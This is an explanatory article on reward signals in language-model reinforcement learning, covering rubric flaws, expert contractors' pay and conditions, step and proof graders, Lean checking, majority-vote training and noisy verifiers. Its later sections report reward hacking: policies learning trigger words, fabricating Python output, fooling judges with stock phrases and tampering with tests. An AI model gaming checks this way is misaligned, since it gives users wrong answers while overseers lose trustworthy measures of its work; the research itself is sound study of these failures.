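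The imbalance is understandable, since a doctor can list the five things a good answer mentions but can't list every way an answer could mislead. Listing these may be even harder for models than for people. The rubrics in these training runs came from RubricHub, an automatically generated collection, whereas physicians wrote HealthBench's and gave 22.5% of the weight to the second group. Gunjal and colleagues found that removing the pitfalls from their model-written rubrics left the HealthBench score unchanged at 37.2%, and they suspect the pitfalls were too vague to penalise bad answers.

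The evidence on rubric design is limited. Mahmoud and colleagues trained only once with each combination of grader and subject, and they didn't rebalance the weights to see whether the answers got better. They compared the panel's verdicts on individual criteria with those of human experts, but the 78.4% depends on the panel's overall preferences, which are a different kind of judgement. Still, the panel preferred the original model in all four main runs, and the loss in overall quality was smaller with the strong grader.

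A criterion itself can also be wrong. One of Gunjal and colleagues' published examples is a question about "immulcifiers", apparently a garbled form of "emulsifiers", and the rubric gives four points for explaining how immulcifiers affect solubility. A policy that treated the word as real could therefore outscore one that pointed out that it doesn't exist.

The pitfalls in their two examples are also worded in opposite ways. The chemistry pitfall is that the answer "must not" make a certain assumption, so a good answer satisfies it. The medical pitfall, "Does not mention the risks" of correcting a patient's blood acidity too quickly, describes a bad answer. The researchers' scoring program treated every pitfall as a description of good behaviour and gave credit when an answer satisfied it. If a grader had read the medical pitfall literally, an answer would have earned credit for leaving out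 the risks.

In other subjects, the right criterion may depend on the reader. Mercor, a company that supplies experts to AI developers, hired comedians from the *Harvard Lampoon* to write rubrics for jokes. Its chief executive, Brendan Foody, told CNN that this was difficult because people find different things funny (Gold, *This doctor is training AI to do her job*).

Researchers have begun to work on both kinds of fault. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a grader known biases to see when a policy starts to exploit those biases. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out random criteria at every step so that the policy can't adapt to one fixed list, though this would not add criteria that the rubric lacks. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a way to repair faulty rubrics before training.

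### Who writes the rubrics, and for how much

Developers buy much of this expertise through Mercor, Scale AI and Surge AI, which recruit professionals as contractors. Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 of these contractors for *You Could Be Next* (2026), a report for The Verge and *New York Magazine*. On one Mercor project, several hundred people made up questions a user might ask, wrote an ideal answer to each and listed the criteria that made it ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers then reviewed it. Some contractors only grade other people's rubrics, and others apply rubrics to a chatbot's answers. Some projects also require questions that the current model gets wrong.

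Advertised pay depends heavily on the profession. Dagens PS, a Swedish business site, collected rates from Mercor's advertisements in September 2026. The table adds figures from a *Wall Street Journal* report that Mint published as *Job seekers find a new source of income*, from PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), and from a Bloomberg report summarised in Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*.

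| Profession | Advertised hourly pay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | $110–250 | Dagens PS |
| Finance experts | $60–180 | Dagens PS |
| Lawyers | $60–150 | Dagens PS |
| Civil rights attorneys | $400 | PYMNTS |
| Poets | up to $150 | Mint |
| Copywriters | from $45 | Dzieza |
| Start-up chief executives and venture capitalists (Surge AI) | up to $1,000 | Slashdot |

Mercor says it pays an average of $111 an hour. It puts the average for AI trainers in general at $31, based on figures from job sites. Advertisements show what a company offers but not how many hours a contractor will get. Some workers confirm the higher rates. A doctor told Fast Company that his hourly pay from Mercor matched his medical salary, and an Italian lawyer said his assignments started at about $80, according to Dagens PS.

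The companies' workforce figures measure different things. Mercor hired more than 30,000 contractors in 2025, has said that about 30,000 work on its platform each week, and now claims more than 100,000 people in its network. Scale AI claims over 700,000 contractors with degrees. Mercor also says it pays more than $4 million a day. At $111 an hour, $4 million buys about 36,000 hours, or eight-hour days for 4,500 people, so most of Mercor's network must be working part-time or waiting for work.

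At these rates, writing a rubric costs far more than grading with it. One retail specialist told Dzieza that Mercor cut the time allowed for each of her tasks from eight hours to five, and then to three and a half. At Mercor's average rate, each task would cost $389 to $888. Rubrics for 5,000 questions, the size of HealthBench, would cost $1.9 million to $4.4 million. A million verdicts from a model grader would cost a few thousand dollars, by the earlier estimate.

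### Working conditions and quality control

Nearly all the Mercor workers Dzieza interviewed said that the requirements grew while the time limits and pay shrank. Katya, a former journalist who asked him not to use her real name, enjoyed writing rubrics on her first project, but Mercor paused it two days after she started and then cancelled it. A later project was almost identical, except that she also had to find questions the model would fail, in the same time and for $8 an hour less. Another worker, Chris, switched off the timing software when a task ran over the time limit and finished it unpaid, because he had seen slow colleagues disappear from the project.

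Longreads quotes the screenwriter Ruth Fowler, who was hired and fired on seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026. Mercor replied that it tries to give workers as much notice as possible when projects change. A communications specialist told the news site Bianet that the rubrics she worked with kept changing, and that team leaders rarely answered questions about them. Her hours fell from twenty a week to a total of three over her last two weeks. Bianet also reports that Scale AI agreed in April 2026 to pay $12.5 million to settle claims that included unpaid waiting time and intrusive monitoring. Surge AI faces claims of wage theft, and Mercor faces lawsuits over a data breach that exposed recorded interviews and screenshots of workers' computers.

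People who stay anonymous for fear of losing work may not be typical, and some of Gold's and Fast Company's interviewees were content. Alice Chiao, an emergency physician who once taught at Stanford, told Gold that she does the work to make medical answers safe and accurate. But the complaints about time also matter for the quality of the rubrics, because a shorter limit leaves less time to think about how an answer might mislead, which rubrics already tend to miss.

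Mercor's quality control starts with an interview by an AI system. Gold says the company's experts consult others in their field before settling on a rubric. Monitoring software then records what contractors do on their computers, partly to stop them from using AI. All these companies forbid AI use because they sell human expertise, and Mercor admits it has caught some people using it. The retail specialist told Dzieza that after the cuts to her time limit, she switched off the monitoring, asked chatbots for questions that would stump them, then had another chatbot make the result sound more human. If contractors write criteria the same way, the developer pays an expert's rate for something close to the rubrics that Gunjal and colleagues' models wrote without reference answers.

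## Stretching a small stock of labels: proof graders, proof checkers and majority votes

Experts are expensive, so developers try to get more out of each label. They can choose carefully what the experts look at, or train a model on the experts' labels and let it label the rest. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) describes an early large project of this kind, in which OpenAI built PRM800K, a collection of about 800,000 human judgements on single steps of mathematical solutions.

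### Judging one step at a time

A verdict on the final answer shows that a solution failed but not where it went wrong. PRM800K's labellers read solutions by a version of GPT-4 and marked each step as positive, negative or neutral. Neutral steps included those that were valid but a poor idea. For most of the project, the labellers stopped at the first negative step. They could see the correct final answer but not a worked solution, since seeing one might have biased them towards its method. To join the project, they had to agree with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on 30 trial questions. The filtered collection covers 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, with about 11 labels per solution.

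OpenAI used the labels to train a process reward model, a grader that estimates the probability that each step is right. Multiplying these probabilities gives a score for the whole solution. A ten-step solution scores 0.82 if the grader gives every step a 98% chance of being right, but only 0.25 if one of those chances drops to 30%.

The researchers did not want people to spend time on obvious mistakes. For each problem, the model wrote many solutions, and a program compared their final answers with the key. The current version of the grader then scored the solutions with wrong answers, and people labelled the highest-scoring ones. A solution with a wrong final answer must contain a wrong step, and a high score means that the grader missed it. The researchers collected most of the labels in ten rounds and retrained the grader between rounds.

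Testing this selection method with human labellers would have cost too much, so Lightman and colleagues used their large grader in place of people and trained smaller graders on its labels. They estimate that choosing solutions this way made the labels about 2.6 times as useful as choosing at random. When they also retrained the model that chose the solutions, training became unstable and the results did not improve, although the project with human labellers had relied on similar retraining.

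OpenAI's system solved 78.2% of 500 MATH problems when the step grader chose among many solutions to each one. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the step grader chose a right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a grader trained on final-answer verdicts and 61.3% for taking the most common answer. The two graders had learned from different solutions, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of step labels. But step labels also did better in the experiments with smaller graders, where both kinds of grader learned from the same solutions.

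Gupta and Joshi, citing *DeepSeekMath*, report that about 20% of PRM800K's labels are wrong. Labellers needed only 75% agreement to join, which makes the error rate less surprising. Lightman and colleagues used their grader only to choose among finished solutions, which is less risky than training a policy against a step grader. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, 43% of the policy's gain in reward disappeared when researchers rephrased its answers, which suggests that the grader had been rewarding wording as well as logic.

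### Grading whole proofs

Many mathematical problems ask for a proof, so they have no final answer to compare with a key. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained a grader for such problems. The team collected 17,503 of them from competitions and had a language model write candidate proofs. Mathematical experts then scored a random sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with minor errors or gaps got 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one got 0.

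The grader learned by reinforcement learning to list a proof's faults and then score it. Its reward was 1 minus the distance between its score and the expert's, so if the expert gave a proof 0 and the grader gave it 0.5, the grader earned 0.5. This reward ignored the list of faults, so the grader could earn the full reward by giving a bad proof the right score while listing a fault that didn't exist.

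To prevent this, experts also scored the quality of the grader's criticisms, and DeepSeek trained a second grader on those scores. The second grader checks whether the reported faults are real and whether they justify the score. DeepSeek then multiplied the first grader's reward by the second grader's mark, so inventing faults lowered the reward. The average quality of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. But the second grader measured that quality after the first had been trained to get high marks from it, so the true improvement may be smaller.

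DeepSeek then trained a policy to write a proof and assess it in the same response. If the response had the right format, its reward was:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × accuracy of the self-assigned score × quality of the self-criticism

A policy that submits a worthless proof and rates it perfect gets a reward of 0. If it gives the same proof a score of 0 and correctly explains what is wrong, it gets 0.24. A perfect proof with a sound assessment gets 1. The policy therefore gets some reward for identifying a proof's flaws, but always gets more for fixing them.

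### When the experts stopped labelling

As the policy improved, its mistakes became harder to find and expert labelling became slower. DeepSeek first helped the experts by showing them several of the grader's analyses of each proof. The researchers noticed that checking a reported fault was easier than finding one, and that models could learn to do this from relatively few examples. They then automated the labelling:

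1. The grader analyses the same proof several times.
2. The second grader checks each analysis that reports a fault, also several times, and a majority decides whether the fault is real.
3. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score survive this check, the proof gets that score.
4. If no reported fault survives, the proof gets 1. Unclear cases go to an expert or out of the data.

Repeated reading can find faults that a single reading usually misses. If the grader detects a particular fault one time in five, sixteen independent readings will find it at least once 97% of the time. But if the grader never detects that kind of fault, more readings don't help. The flawed proof gets the top score, and the next version of the grader is trained to treat it as sound.

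In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. Shao and colleagues write that quality checks showed the automatic labels "aligned well with expert judgments", but they give no figure for the agreement. They also do not say how many proofs or criticisms the experts had scored by then, so the reader cannot tell how much expert work the method saved.

The evidence about the finished model is better, because experts marked its competition proofs. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. To find these proofs, the system started with 64 attempts at each problem, analysed each attempt 64 times and revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds. The results show that the grader can guide a thorough search to correct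 proofs, but they don't measure the accuracy of the labels used in training. The paper also reports that the model beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 easier problems, but DeepSeek's own grader judged those proofs, and only DeepSeek's model had trained to score well with it.

### What Lean can certify

A proof assistant such as Lean can check a proof without relying on a model's judgement. The mathematician or the policy writes both the statement and the proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules. Checking a proof usually takes seconds, even if finding it took years. A Lean proof covers every case in the statement, unlike a program test.

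The kernel certifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement. A person or a model still has to check that the statement matches the original problem, and small mistakes can matter a lot. In Lean, for example, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 0 − 1 is 0. Suppose the original claim is that subtracting 1 from a number and then adding 1 gives the number back. If the translation uses natural numbers, the claim fails at zero, and Lean will reject every attempt to prove it.

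A translation can also make a problem too easy. If the translation requires a number to be both greater than 2 and less than 1, no such number exists, so any conclusion about it can be proved. A policy could earn a reward with a trivial proof that has nothing to do with the intended problem.

Defects like these are common in the collections that researchers use to test provers. According to Gupta and Joshi, *Faults in our formal benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited five of these collections and reported 4,833 findings, 398 of them mechanically proven. Some statements were empty in the way just described, and some of the testing software had loopholes. Both faults inflate scores. Other statements were impossible to prove, which lowers scores. The counts don't show what share of the problems was faulty.

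A bad translation matters less when a policy is being trained to write formal proofs, because a valid proof of a slightly different statement is still useful practice. But when Lean is used to check the answer to a question in ordinary language, a bad translation can produce a wrong verdict.

### The most common answer as a label

Some methods train a policy without any expert labels or answer key. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sampled 64 responses to each question from the policy and treated the most common answer as correct. It then trained the policy on 32 of those responses, rewarding the ones that matched that answer. The questions came from the same tests later used to evaluate the policy, but training did not use the answer keys.

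Training on majority votes may do more than reinforce the answers the policy already favors, because a wrong label can still produce mostly correct rewards. Suppose the policy gives 16 answers, all wrong, and the most common appears only twice. That answer becomes the label, so its two copies wrongly earn a reward. The other 14 answers don't match it and correctly earn nothing, so 14 of the 16 rewards are right.

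| The policy's 16 answers | Label | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 6 right, no wrong answer given more than 4 times | Right | 16 |
| None right, most common wrong answer given twice | Wrong | 14 |
| 3 right, 5 sharing one wrong answer, 8 scattered | Wrong | 8 |
| None right, 12 sharing one wrong answer | Wrong | 4 |

This happened often when Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 2024 AIME. At the start, 92% of the rewards were correct even though only 37% of the labels were. The policy's most common answers made up 16.6% of its responses, so when a label was wrong, most wrong answers still did not match it.

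The 92% overstates the quality of the training signal. With a true answer key, all 16 answers in the second row would earn 0, and GRPO would leave the policy unchanged. With the majority label, the two matching answers each get an advantage of +2.65 and the other 14 get −0.38, so the update pushes the policy towards a wrong answer even though seven-eighths of the rewards are correct. When answers are this scattered, the most common one may change from step to step, and some of these pushes would then cancel out.

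The policy's accuracy on the AIME still rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. On several tests, a single answer from the trained policy was right more often than the original policy's majority vote. Gupta and Joshi caution that Qwen2.5-Math may have seen the AIME and MATH problems before, which casts doubt on any result with this model on those tests. But Llama-3.1-8B also improved, from 4.6% to 10.0% on the AIME and from 48.6% to 63.7% on the 500 MATH problems.

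The method works less well on problems the model is less able to solve. Zuo and colleagues trained a smaller Qwen model separately on each difficulty level of the MATH problems. Accuracy rose by 45.4 points on the easiest level but only 16.8 on the hardest.

### Collapse in longer training

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) explains why training on majority votes eventually goes wrong. If the policy trained to the optimum on a fixed majority label, with a KL penalty of strength β, its odds of giving the majority answer would be multiplied by e^(1/β). Suppose that factor is 3 and the policy gives the majority answer 40% of the time. Three rounds of such training would raise that share to 67%, then 86%, then 95%. Real updates move only part of the way, but in the same direction. The calculation is the same whether the majority answer is right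 or wrong.

The researchers tested this by training a model with 1.7 billion parameters on about 17,000 mathematics questions. At first, majority voting did at least as well as true labels. Then accuracy fell while the majority-vote reward kept rising. According to Gupta and Joshi, the share of correct rewards in one run dropped from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps. When He and colleagues tried many settings, even the most stable ones led to collapse after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the questions.

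Other rewards based on the policy's own confidence also failed. When the reward was the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, the policy learned to write very short answers, because each extra token lowers the product. Rewards based on average uncertainty per token led the policy to repeat itself.

Small sets of questions seem to be safer. He et al. suggest that training on a few questions changes the policy only locally, which would explain why training on the 30 AIME problems can work. In one experiment, they used a confidence reward to train separately on each of six problems for which the most highly rewarded answer was usually wrong. The policy still went from wrong to right on two other problems, because its confidence happened to favour the right answers there and the training strengthened that tendency too.

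Average accuracy can hide losses on individual problems. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how the correct answer can lose its majority during training, after which the reward pushes the model away from it. Gupta and Joshi report that, across the three models in that paper, the models stopped solving 21.6% of the problems and learned to solve only 0.7%, while average accuracy stayed level or rose. A model can raise its average by becoming more consistent on problems it already tends to solve, even as it stops solving others.

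### Checking the majority answer with Lean

An outside check on the majority answer can stop training from reinforcing a common mistake. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) takes the most common answer among the policy's responses, and a separate system translates the question and that answer into Lean and looks for a proof. If it finds one, the responses with that answer get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0. Checking only the most common answer saves a lot of computing, since a group of responses may contain many different answers and each would need its own translation and proof.

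If the system finds no proof, the method lowers the reward for the majority answer and raises it for the more popular of the other answers. Suppose four of eight responses give one answer, three give another and one gives a third. With the penalty strength set to 1, each of the four majority responses gets −0.25, each of the three gets +0.33 and the last gets 0. These rewards add up to zero, but because they differ, the policy can still learn from them.

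This fallback is risky because the system may fail to prove a right answer if it translated the question badly or didn't search for long enough. The policy then loses reward for the right answer and gains it for the most popular wrong one. The system also accepts some wrong answers, even though Lean checks the proofs. Gupta and Joshi report a precision of 84.5%, so more than one in seven of the accepted answers was wrong.

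Gupta and Joshi report that the method nevertheless did about as well as training with true labels for all three models tested, based on averages over nine tests. For one model, the averages were 35.40 with the Lean check and 35.56 with true labels. The models were small, with up to about 7 billion parameters, and were trained on mathematics, which is easier to translate into Lean than most subjects.

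Even a poor checker can improve a majority vote if it only changes how much each answer counts. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), answers that pass a tool-based check get more weight. Gupta and Joshi report that the checker's precision was only 25% to 39%, but that the weighted vote beat ordinary majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and test. Using the same checker to discard answers made results worse.

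### Buying labels where they matter

A developer can also pay for true labels on some questions and use majority votes on the rest. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment from *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) in which the researchers bought labels for 20% of the problems. Training collapsed when they chose those problems at random, but not when they targeted particular ones.

Labels chosen at random mostly go to problems the vote already got right. In the tool-verification study, the majority answer was wrong on 25.85% of the 500 MATH problems, or about 129. A hundred random labels would correct about 26 of those mistakes, but they would correct 100 if the developer knew which answers were wrong and labeled only those problems.

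In practice, the developer has to guess which problems to label. The extinction-window paper tracks two quantities that need no answer key: the share of responses that agree with the leading answer, and how often the leading answer has changed in recent steps. A low share or frequent changes could show where a label is worth buying. But these signals would miss problems on which the policy keeps giving the same wrong answer, where majority voting does the most harm. OpenAI could find such confident mistakes for PRM800K because it already had the final answers.

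## Verdicts made wrong on purpose: what each kind of error does to training

How much a developer should spend on preventing wrong verdicts depends on how much harm they do. To measure that harm, researchers take a task with a nearly perfect checker, change some of its verdicts on purpose, train a policy on the changed verdicts, and compare it with one trained on the originals. Random errors have very different effects from errors that depend on what the policy writes. Random errors are easier to understand, because a short calculation predicts most of their effect.

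### How random errors shrink the signal

Suppose a checker accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones. A right answer then earns an average reward of 0.8 and a wrong one 0.1, where a perfect checker would give 1 and 0. Training can favour right answers only because of this difference, which has shrunk from 1 to 0.7. In general:

J = (1 − false negative rate) − false positive rate = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

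The false negative rate is the share of right answers that the checker rejects, and the false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Statisticians call J Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect checker, 0 for one that decides by coin toss, and negative if wrong answers are more likely to pass than right ones.

The equations in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) imply that the average update is J times what a perfect checker would produce. Random errors make the steps smaller and less regular, but on average the steps still point the right way. This result assumes that the errors are random, with the same two rates for every question and wording, and it leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

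Rad, Filom and colleagues showed in *Rate or Fate?* (2026) that, with that division, the gap between the average advantages of right and wrong answers is J ÷ σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the verdicts. Errors change σ as well as J, but σ is never negative, so the gap still has the same sign as J. In their mathematical model, a policy learns if J is positive, drifts if J is zero and gets steadily worse if J is negative.

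### Two checkers with known mistakes

Cai and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Math-7B answer 500 MATH problems and counted the mistakes of two checkers. A rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers but rejected 52 right ones, including 0.028672, which equals the answer key's 448/15625. A model grader rejected 81 right answers and accepted 168 wrong ones, including a garbled copy of the question followed by a string of empty answer boxes.

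Of all 500 answers, the rule wrongly accepted 0% and wrongly rejected 10.4%, while the grader wrongly accepted 33.6% and wrongly rejected 16.2%. The formula needs separate error rates for right and wrong answers, so putting these percentages straight into it would give incorrect J values of 0.90 for the rule and 0.50 for the grader. For the same reason, the figure quoted earlier from Gupta and Joshi's survey, that this rule rejected 10.4% of correct answers, is too low. If 300 of the 500 answers were right, J would be 1 − 52/300, or 0.83, for the rule and 1 − 168/200 − 81/300, or −0.11, for the grader. No split of right and wrong answers gives the grader a J above 0.04, so on these answers it was at best slightly better than a coin toss.

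The training results are consistent with this. A rule-based reward raised the same model's average over six mathematics tests from 25.2% to 41.1%, while a model grader raised it only to 29.6%. A small Llama model trained with the grader fell from 12.6% to 8.7%.

### Hard questions and easy ones

The answers a checker accepts are less likely to be right on harder questions, even if its error rates stay the same, because the model gets fewer of those questions right. Suppose the checker rejects 5% of right answers and accepts 5% of wrong ones. If half of the model's answers are right, 95% of the accepted answers are right. If only one in ten is right, then out of 1,000 answers the checker accepts 95 of the 100 right ones and 45 of the 900 wrong ones, so 68% of accepted answers are right. If one in a hundred is right, that share falls to 16%.

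Dividing by the standard deviation adds to the loss. The table uses Rad and colleagues' formula to show the advantage gap for three checkers, all with J = 0.9, as a percentage of the gap a perfect checker would produce in a large group.

| Right answers | 5% errors of each kind | 10% false positives only | 10% false negatives only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 78% | 69% | 94% |
| 1 in 2 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
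| 9 in 10 | 78% | 94% | 69% |

J predicts the damage from wrong verdicts well when about half the answers are right. It underestimates the damage from false positives on hard questions and from false negatives on easy ones. The damage on hard questions matters more because the policy has more left to learn there.

This pattern may explain two findings that seem to conflict. Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs and randomly changed the verdicts of the tests. Gupta and Joshi report that the model reached 20.8% with correct verdicts. At J = 0.3, it reached 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives. Most programs failed, so false positives should indeed have done more harm. But *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mitsuhashi and colleagues found false negatives more damaging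 on the much easier GSM8K problems. The experiments may also have differed in other important ways.

Rad and colleagues say that noise changes the "rate, not fate" of training, meaning that when J is positive, the policy gets to the same place more slowly. In their model, cutting the remaining errors to a hundredth late in training takes ten times as many steps with a perfect checker, and a hundred times as many if the checker sometimes rejects right answers. Developers stop long before the policy catches up, so the delay shows up as a lower final score, as it did in the Python experiment. Gupta and Joshi add that under a KL penalty the policy settles at a level that depends on J, so longer training may not close the gap.

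### Training on flipped verdicts

Some policies can learn despite many random errors. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (2025), Lv, Xie and colleagues reversed every verdict for 40% of the training questions. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on the 500 MATH problems, compared with 75.85% when all the verdicts were correct. J was −1 on the reversed questions and 1 on the others, for an average of 0.2. The policy presumably learned because habits that helped on one question also helped on others. With half the questions reversed, the average J was zero and the policy learned nothing. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% reversed, even though the average J was 0.4, which should only have slowed learning.

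Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye tested programs in *An Imperfect Verifier Is Good Enough* (2026). Gupta and Joshi report that reversing every verdict in up to 15% of groups left the best validation reward within two points of normal training, whereas reversing 10% of individual verdicts lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. GRPO's arithmetic may explain the difference. If all the answers in a group are wrong, the policy still learns nothing when all of them are accepted, but accepting just one strongly reinforces that answer.

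The same researchers also tried real model graders instead of artificial errors. Training levelled off at a reward of 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter grader, compared with 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter one. So the verifier can be imperfect, but the choice of model still matters.

In *Noise-Corrected GRPO* (2026), independent random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Part of the drop came from the training set-up, which left out clipping, a common limit on how far each update can move the policy. In a short test, restoring clipping raised the score with these errors by about six points.

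### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows the error rates, the rewards are easy to adjust. Cai and colleagues' first correction is:

corrected reward = (reward − false positive rate) ÷ J

With the rates from the first example (10% false positives and 20% false negatives), an accepted answer gets a reward of 0.9 ÷ 0.7, or 1.29, and a rejected one gets −0.1 ÷ 0.7, or −0.14. Right answers then average 1 and wrong ones 0, as they would with a perfect checker. But when J is close to zero, the division makes individual rewards very large, so a few unlucky verdicts can dominate an update. The second correction avoids the division and needs only the false negative rate. Here it weights accepted answers by +0.2 and rejected ones by −0.8, so right answers average zero and the policy learns by moving away from wrong ones.

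Both corrections only shift or scale the rewards. GRPO's advantage formula removes such changes, as it did with the two ways of scoring a rubric, so Cai and colleagues had to stop dividing by the group's standard deviation. With the second correction, they also stopped subtracting the group's mean.

They tested the second correction with a real rule-based checker. To estimate its false negative rate during training, they sent about 10% of the rejected answers to TinyV, the small model that rechecks rejections. With the correction, four small models averaged 1.4 to 2.4 points higher on the six mathematics tests than with the rule alone. Using TinyV only to accept right answers that the rule had rejected, without the correction, gave lower scores than the rule alone for three of the four models, although TinyV's developers reported gains.

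It isn't clear why the corrections help. Random errors don't change the average direction of the update, so that doesn't need correcting, and Egashira and colleagues describe the method as effectively a change in the learning rate (the size of each step). Part of the gain may come from dropping the group comparison. But random errors did more harm in Cai and colleagues' experiments than the theory predicts. After training with artificial errors, Llama-3.2-3B's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions unrelated to its training, fell from 73.9% to 43.9%, a drop that either correction prevented.

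The corrections also helped when errors depended partly on the format of the answer. In that test, the checker accepted 20% of wrong answers, and rejected 5% of right answers in some formats and 45% in others. The policy's average fell from 20.3% to 17.6% without a correction, but rose to 31.2% with one correction and 31.9% with the other. But the second correction failed on Zhu and Kang's wrong answer keys. Nobody in Gupta and Joshi's survey had tested either correction against an error that the policy can learn to exploit.

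### Errors the policy can learn to cause

Egashira and colleagues studied exploitable errors using sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can compute the right answers, so the researchers knew the true reward throughout. They trained OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B-Base with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and added one kind of error to the checker in each run.

| Error added to the checker | Effect on true accuracy |
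|---|---|
| Random errors, at rates of 20% or 50% | Mostly a delay |
| Rejects right answers that contain a formula mark | Delay |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the true result | Plateau |
| Accepts every answer that contains "Certainly" | Plateau |
| Accepts every answer that contains "python" | Collapse |

Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 85.6% with a perfect checker, 64.3% with the "Certainly" error and 0.6% with the "python" error. They also mention a checker that rejected correct answers in English, which led the policy to answer in Chinese.

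J can't explain the collapse. The checker with the "python" error still accepted every right answer, so its false negative rate was zero and J could not be negative. Rad and colleagues' theory therefore predicts that the policy would learn slowly at worst.

The policy learned whole ways of answering that included the trigger words, rather than just adding the words to its usual answers. When the trigger word was "python", it stopped calculating, wrote something that looked like a Python program, and made up the program's output. For the sum above, it gave −33.054 instead of 79.637. If ordinary calculation is right 40% of the time, it earns an average reward of 0.4, while the imitation program earns 1 every time. Training therefore replaces the calculation with the imitation, even though the checker still accepts correct calculations.

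A correct calculation can start with "Certainly", so the model kept doing the arithmetic even as it learned to add the word. But once nearly every answer contained it, nearly every answer passed. The model then had no differences in verdicts within groups to learn from, and accuracy stayed about where it was. Accepting answers close to the true result had the same effect, and the false positive rate was close to 100% by about step 50.

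The size of the loss roughly followed the product of the average advantage a trigger brought and how often the policy produced it before training. The policy did not learn to exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. The overall error rate predicted the damage poorly. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the true result caused a collapse, while one that accepted them on both sides, and so made more errors, caused only a plateau. This may be because a one-sided checker rewards a policy for shifting its answers away from the correct one.

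Gupta and Joshi report that when they used the true checker on every tenth step, runs that had plateaued without it improved after a delay. Preventing collapse required using it on every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the trigger.

Real graders have similar weaknesses. According to Gupta and Joshi, *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that some graders accepted answers containing only a colon or a stock opening phrase. In one training run, 94.26% of the policy's outputs became "Thought Process:". In *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025), five of ten runs on MATH problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers. Training the grader to reject the phrases that had fooled it prevented these collapses, but a new search still found phrases that the improved grader accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time.

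### "Good enough" and "destructive"

Plesner and colleagues call an imperfect verifier "good enough" and Zhu and Kang call noisy data "destructive", but Gupta and Joshi point out that the two claims concern different errors. Plesner and colleagues, like Lv and colleagues, reversed verdicts at random, whereas Zhu and Kang used wrong answer keys, which make the same error each time.

Wrong answer keys and gaps in program tests did limited harm because each mostly affected only its own question. The fine-tuned grader that accepted empty responses did much more harm because the model being trained could exploit that weakness on every question. A developer who compares checkers by error rate alone could therefore choose the worse one. Qwen2.5-7B lost less than four points when 40% of the questions had reversed verdicts, while a single trigger word ruined a policy in Egashira and colleagues' experiment.

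The effect of an error also depends on the model being trained. Gupta and Joshi cite *Countdown-Code* (2026), in which six models first imitated a set of examples, 1.2% of which cheated by tampering with the test. Two of the models, both from the Qwen family, then learned to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. The other four, including Llama-3.1-8B, cheated little or not at all.

### Random rewards on Qwen2.5-Math

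*Spurious Rewards* (2026) reports that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards raised its accuracy on the 500 MATH problems by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Random rewards ignore the answer, so they have a J of zero and should teach the model nothing. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and most of the gains disappeared on the 2025 AIME. Gupta and Joshi describe three competing explanations.

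*Spurious Rewards* attributes the result to clipping, which usually stops an update from raising a token's probability by more than a set proportion, such as 20%. A token with a probability of 90% can't rise by 20%, so the limit never applies to it, but a rare token soon reaches the limit. Random rewards raise and lower token probabilities equally often, but clipping could favour whatever the policy already tends to write. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing code, which happens to work well on these problems.

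*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2026) suggests that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen the 500 MATH problems used to test it. Given the first 60% of each problem, it correctly completed 54.6% of them, whereas Llama-3.1-8B completed 3.8%. Random rewards may therefore have helped Qwen recall memorised answers. On a new test that it could not have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

*Exploration vs. Exploitation* (2026) disputes the first explanation, arguing that clipping has too small an effect. It finds that some models outside the Qwen family also gain from random rewards, and suggests that the strength of the model explains the gains instead. The three studies used different prompts, settings and models, so the question remains open.

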